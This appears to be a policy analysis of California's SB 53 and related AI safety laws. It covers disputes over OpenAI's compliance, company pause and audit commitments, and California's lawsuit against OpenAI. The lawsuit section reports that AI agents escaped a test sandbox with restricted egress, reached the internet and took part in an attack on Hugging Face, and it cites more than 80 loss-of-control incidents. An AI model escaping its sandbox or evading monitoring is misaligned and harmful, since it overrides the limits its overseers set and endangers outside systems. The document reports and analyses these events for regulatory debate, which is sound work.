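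### The February accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not activated all the safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards against misalignment once a model was rated High in cybersecurity, and the group found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before deployment, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's separate legal framework did not exist until May, and in the answers Nolan reports, OpenAI does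 not dispute that the Preparedness Framework was binding.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Proxy tests and internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that autonomy.

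Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher writes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two independent commentators, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

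The critics have the better case on the wording. OpenAI had tied the misalignment safeguards to the High cybersecurity threshold, and its explanation adds a second condition. Gallagher also notes that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. That acknowledgment suggests OpenAI did not think its framework was clear.

OpenAI's position is stronger on fairness. As a precaution, it classified the model as High when it could have waited for better evidence. If the state penalises a company for failing to meet every requirement that follows from a cautious classification, other companies will have a reason to classify their models less cautiously.

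Under the good-faith exception, OpenAI's statement that it had complied would be lawful if its reading of the framework was wrong but honest and reasonable. The missing safeguards would still be a breach, because the exception does not cover conduct. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and legislators gave no rule for interpreting frameworks. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for frameworks would remove much of the advantage of vague wording.

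OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework a week earlier. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before it released the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

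### The September accusation about risk tiers

By September, OpenAI had a Frontier Governance Framework that sorted models into risk tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and their system cards had no sections matching the framework's categories.

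OpenAI repeated that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach. It pointed to the results it had published under the framework. The Midas Project replied that the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

Of the accusation's two claims, the one about missing tiers is weak. Forlini writes that OpenAI promised to assign each new model a tier in every category. But in the framework, OpenAI says only that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of its listed categories. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but does not expressly promise to publish a tier.

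For weapons and cyberattacks, readers also lose little information when a tier is missing. Someone who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity can work out that it probably belongs in Tier 3.

The claim about loss of control is much stronger. OpenAI's framework states that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control and documents the results in the report that serves as the transparency report California requires. SB 53 required OpenAI to summarise the results of any loss-of-control assessment of Astra in that report, and if OpenAI made no such assessment, it seems to have broken its framework.

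OpenAI could say that it had published part of the assessment under another name, because its Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which the legal framework places under loss of control. That defense would not cover a model's ability to evade monitoring, which is central to the higher loss-of-control tiers. OpenAI could also argue that the June preview was mainly for evaluation by outsiders, which SB 53 does not count as deployment, but it could hardly make that argument about GPT-5.6 or Astra.

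The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $6 million if it counted a failure to follow the framework and a failure to publish a compliant report separately.

The two disputes bear differently on the argument about vagueness. In February, OpenAI relied on wording it called ambiguous in a policy it had written before SB 53 existed. In September, it was defending a document it had written for the law, and OpenAI's best answer to the claim about tiers is the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". That is some evidence that qualified language protects a company, whether or not OpenAI chose the phrase for that reason. The claim about loss of control still stands because OpenAI wrote plainly that it makes the assessment and the statute requires a summary.

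### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served the company with a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

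Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies.

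According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, of which it had disclosed 27. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had cooperated constructively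 with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. That is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

Pusateri's point about other labs has some merit, since Anthropic's models also entered real organisations' systems during tests. But it does not rebut the allegation of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own controls.

Bonta repeated the accusations in his November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The allegations have not been tested in court.

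### Why the state may have relied on older laws

The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53 either, and neither does the summary in the California Attorney General's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A breach of SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use a violation of another statute to prove a claim under it. But the remedies Xinhua lists do not include SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million.

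The table compares the two laws as they would apply to OpenAI.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney General, for the penalty | Attorney General and private parties, among others |
| What the plaintiff must prove | A breach of the framework, a banned false statement, or a missing document or incident report | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
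| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation by each defendant |
| Other remedies | None in the penalty section | Court orders, repayment and, if the state succeeds, surrender of profits |

The simplest explanation is probably that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models, and SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties. The public nuisance claim likewise asks the court to order OpenAI to end a danger to the public.

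Penalties under the older law could also be higher. If two defendants each committed 200 violations, their combined maximum penalty would equal the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If a court counted every misled user as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum for a million users would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. A judge would be very unlikely to impose that much, but the possibility gives the state more leverage than a few SB 53 violations at $1 million each.

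SB 53 would also have been harder to apply. Its ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its framework, so the state might have to show that OpenAI's claims about its test environments concerned a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can make the simpler argument that OpenAI described its testing as safer than it was.

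OpenAI's framework does contain one sentence that bears directly on the attack. In the security section, OpenAI wrote, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means that models run in an isolated environment where outgoing connections are limited by default. The agents got out of their sandbox and onto the internet, so the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI had not done what it promised.

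OpenAI could answer that it did have a sandbox and restricted connections, and that the models found a way around them. The sentence describes a precaution without guaranteeing that it will work. OpenAI could add that the framework covers internal use only "in some cases" and that one of the models was unreleased. If the framework had promised that staff would watch every cybersecurity test, or stop a test at the first sign of escape, the state would have had a much clearer claim. The attack therefore shows what critics of vague promises worry about, although OpenAI published this framework less than two months before the attack and could not have known which promises would matter.

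The Attorney General's use of older laws does not imply that OpenAI complied with SB 53. Legislators specified that SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so he can use the older laws now and seek penalties under SB 53 later. He may also lack the evidence to prove that OpenAI breached its framework, given his complaint that the company has handed over so little.

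Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order and argues that none of the companies has a reliable way to control its models. The groups could not have sued for a penalty under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can do that. But California courts have let private plaintiffs base unfair competition claims on statutes that give them no right to sue directly. If a court accepted a breach of a safety framework as an "unlawful" practice, private groups that met the Unfair Competition Law's other requirements could ask a judge to order a company to follow its framework, even if the Attorney General did not act.

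## Company promises and outside checks that the laws left out

A developer can comply with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act without promising to stop for any danger, meeting a minimum level of safety, or letting an auditor check its work. Legislators could have copied all three measures from company frameworks or earlier bills.

| | Where it appeared | In the final laws |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to halt until safeguards are ready | In METR's comparison of twelve company frameworks, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development | Not required |
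| Minimum level of safety | SB 1047's duty of reasonable care; the ban on risky deployments in the passed RAISE Act | None |
| Third-party audit | SB 1047; SB 53 between July and September 2025 | None |

### Promises to stop training or release

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. If temporary measures failed, it would withdraw a released model and delete the weights of any model it could not secure. It would also pause training of equally capable models "until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

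Anthropic used effective compute to judge whether models were equally capable. If one model needed the security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company could have trained a second model only up to the first one's effective compute. The pause depended only on protecting the weights from theft, so training could continue once they were secure, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were unfinished.

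The pause clause was therefore narrower than it sounds. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that same month, so there was soon little left for the clause to stop. Anthropic had not yet written the next standard, ASL-4, but it had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. In principle, it would therefore also have had to stop if it failed to work out ASL-4.

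Other companies made simpler promises, mostly about release.

| | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will pause training" until the security standard is in place | Will delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors |
| OpenAI | No deployment at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | New legal framework: no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
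| Meta | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" |

Google went the other way in one respect, by requiring safeguards before some high-risk internal uses as well as before release.

Anthropic made the largest change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 revision the most significant update to the policy so far. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

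The new commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research seems to be getting automated fast enough to double the rate of progress. Anthropic would delay only while it believed it had a significant lead. If a rival seemed likely to build a similar model within a few months, the commitment probably would not apply.

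Anthropic also made promises that apply when it can be confident that other developers are taking similar care. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it decides to go ahead largely because its rivals already pose similar risks, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They have a reasonable case, because Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the commitment was always conditional, because that policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them.

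Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise is also a good argument for a legal duty to halt. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, but a law could require all the large American developers to pause under the same conditions. Such a law might not stop a foreign developer, and legislators would still have to define the danger that triggers a pause.

### A minimum level of safety

Anthropic's current policy shows how far a company's promises can fall short of what it thinks safety requires. In the policy, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself alongside those it recommends for the whole industry.

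For a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, not even a malicious employee with the highest access. It thinks this would probably require security at roughly RAND's fourth level and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. It expects to lead the industry but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

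Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act specifies how strong a developer's safety argument must be. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose arguments are adequate.

This goes further than Anthropic's position in 2024, when it asked California not to prescribe or enforce the contents of a safety protocol. Anthropic still does not want fixed technical rules, but it now accepts that an outsider should be able to reject a developer's case for safety, a power that neither state's law gives anyone.

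### What an auditor would have checked

Under the July 2025 amendments to SB 53, an auditor would have reported each year whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its protocol, and identified any passages too unclear to judge. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer would have had to provide any material the auditor reasonably needed. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of general-purpose models. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing.

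The audit would have been useful in several of this year's disputes. After the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor would have had to report either that OpenAI had broken its framework or that the framework was unclear. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think mode, an auditor could have checked internal records to find out which model Google was running.

But an annual audit would often come too late to affect a release. Gallagher complains that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model is released, and the committee's auditor could not have either. An auditor who found a breach in December could only have reported that a model released in February should have had more safeguards.

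The auditor's independence was another weak point. The developer would have chosen its own auditor, and the bill did not define "independent". An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a maximum penalty of $10,000, which is small compared with what a company earning over $100 million a year could pay for repeat business.

Anthropic has stricter rules for the people who review its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies.

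### Whether auditors were ready

The committee delayed the first audits until 2030 because commenters on the working group's draft report had called the field immature. They said that outside evaluators lacked agreed standards and a reliable science of measurement, and often could not access the models. According to the committee, three other California AI bills that year faced similar concerns.

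These are good reasons to doubt outside tests of a model's abilities, but they apply less to audits of compliance. An auditor can check whether a company ran the four tests it promised without needing a new science. The bill also dealt with access by requiring developers to hand over the necessary material. An auditor would need technical judgement to assess a vaguer promise, such as one to make safeguards "robust", but could also report that the promise was too unclear to check.

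The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection blurred the same distinction when it argued for audits. It quoted the working group's case for many independent outside testers, but an auditor hired by the developer to check its paperwork has none of those advantages. The committee's own comparison with students grading their own exams was a better argument because it applies directly to a company that reports on its own compliance.

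The committee also thought the state could create a market for auditors by requiring audits. Firms have little reason to train specialists for a service that nobody has to buy. That argument supports passing the requirement early but delaying its start. The July text included such a delay before legislators dropped the audits.

### Auditors without a legal duty

Some companies have since voluntarily agreed to outside checks. Anthropic says it will hire a third party about once a year to review whether it has followed the main procedures in its safety policy. This review resembles the audit that legislators removed from SB 53, except that Anthropic can cancel it by changing its policy.

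Anthropic also wants outside experts to publish their views on its risk reports, including whether the reasoning is sound and the redactions are justified. It requires such a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. The company calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Gallagher names the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as one group trying to fill that gap.

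On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord originally had no deadlines.

In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in December, and names SpaceX in place of xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

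These dates weaken the argument that the industry needed until 2030. If the six companies can find qualified auditors by December 31, the market is at least large enough to begin. But hiring an auditor is much easier than completing a good audit, and Stan points out that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies must also hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Since those standards are internal, the auditors may end up checking rules the companies wrote for themselves.

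### Disclosure or standards set by the state

SB 53 is based on the view that companies should choose their own safety rules and the state should require them to publish and follow those rules. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, defends this approach because AI changes quickly. According to Gallagher, Ball also thinks technologists should lead. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed the bill.

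Detailed standards would probably age quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In the latest, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. If a leading developer cannot yet write detailed rules for its own models, a state agency would probably struggle to write them for all developers.

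Part of the difficulty is measurement. Suppose a state banned any model that raised novices' success at a dangerous task by more than 10 percentage points. If a trial compared 40 novices using the model with 40 working without it, and success rates were around 20%, the margin of error would be about 18 points, so the state could not reliably tell a permitted model from a banned one. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 500 people in each group.

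This argument doesn't rule out simpler requirements. Legislators could require developers to test every new model for biological risk, or ban them from weakening their frameworks between a test and a release. These rules would not become outdated as testing methods improved. SB 53 already has rules like these. It sets deadlines for incident reports and requires a transparency report by the time a model is released.

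This year's evidence is mixed on another assumption made by supporters of disclosure, that publicity will make companies behave better. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI and xAI of breaking their frameworks only because both companies had published them. But the accusations did not get the problems fixed. OpenAI stood by its release, and xAI later dropped the dishonesty limit it had been accused of ignoring.

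Gallagher wants minimum standards that the companies do not write themselves, arguing that competition puts constant pressure on safety commitments. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic's explanation of its February revision strongly supports this part of the argument.

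Gallagher's prediction that companies' self-written rules will converge on the weakest ones is less certain. Her evidence is mostly cases where she thinks a company failed, so it cannot show how often companies keep their promises. The evidence in Zhu's study of policy revisions is more mixed, since Meta and Google also added many new commitments in 2026.

Gallagher also argues that an audit is of little use if the company's own standards lack substance. She thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow. The July version of SB 53 would have solved only half of this problem, because an auditor could have criticised a promise for being vague but not for being weak. For example, a company that promised to give each model one multiple-choice test and release it whatever the score would have passed every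 year if it kept that promise.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose an alternative to choosing between company rules and government rules. The government would define the results it wants and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Competition would give these bodies a reason to improve their methods. They might also compete by being lenient, since developers would presumably prefer that, and the government would have to revoke the licences of bodies that were too lenient. It would also need a way to measure the results, which brings back the problem of small trials.

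The evidence therefore supports some basic requirements now, mainly about how developers test their models and who checks their work. It gives much less support for precise limits on model capabilities.

### The case against compulsory disclosure

Chamber of Progress thought even the July 2025 version of SB 53 went too far. In its letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, the association argued that developers would have to plan for speculative misuse instead of addressing demonstrable harms. It also thought detailed reports would reveal business strategy and show attackers a model's weaknesses. Redactions would not fully solve this, because a developer had to describe the kind of material it removed and why.

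The point about redactions has some merit. If a company writes that it has removed a description of an unfixed weakness in its monitoring, an attacker learns that the weakness exists. But the bill required such explanations only as far as the reasons for secrecy allowed, so the company could have been much less specific. Companies had also been publishing frameworks for almost two years by then, and the letter includes no example of an attacker who had used one.

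The association's concern for start-ups became even weaker after the committee added a revenue threshold, which legislators later raised. The objection about speculative harms is harder to dismiss, because nobody can prove in advance that a catastrophe will happen. But SB 53 mostly requires large developers to explain how they manage these risks, and many of them had already said they take the risks seriously.

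The White House has also opposed state AI laws. Gallagher writes that its legislative recommendations of March 20, 2026 called for federal law to override them, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards. Six months later, the administration published an accord in which companies agreed to outside auditors, which neither California nor New York requires. The administration seems to object more to states making the rules than to outside checks.

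### New York's proposals for 2026

New York politicians have proposed adding minimum standards and audits. Senator Gounardes's bill would have the state's new AI office set the standards, and the "RAISE Act 2.0" proposal would require audits by state-licensed auditors.

State licences would address one weakness of the audits in SB 53, because auditors who were too lenient could lose their licence. But until the office had written its minimum standards, licensed auditors could only check whether a company followed the framework it had written for itself.
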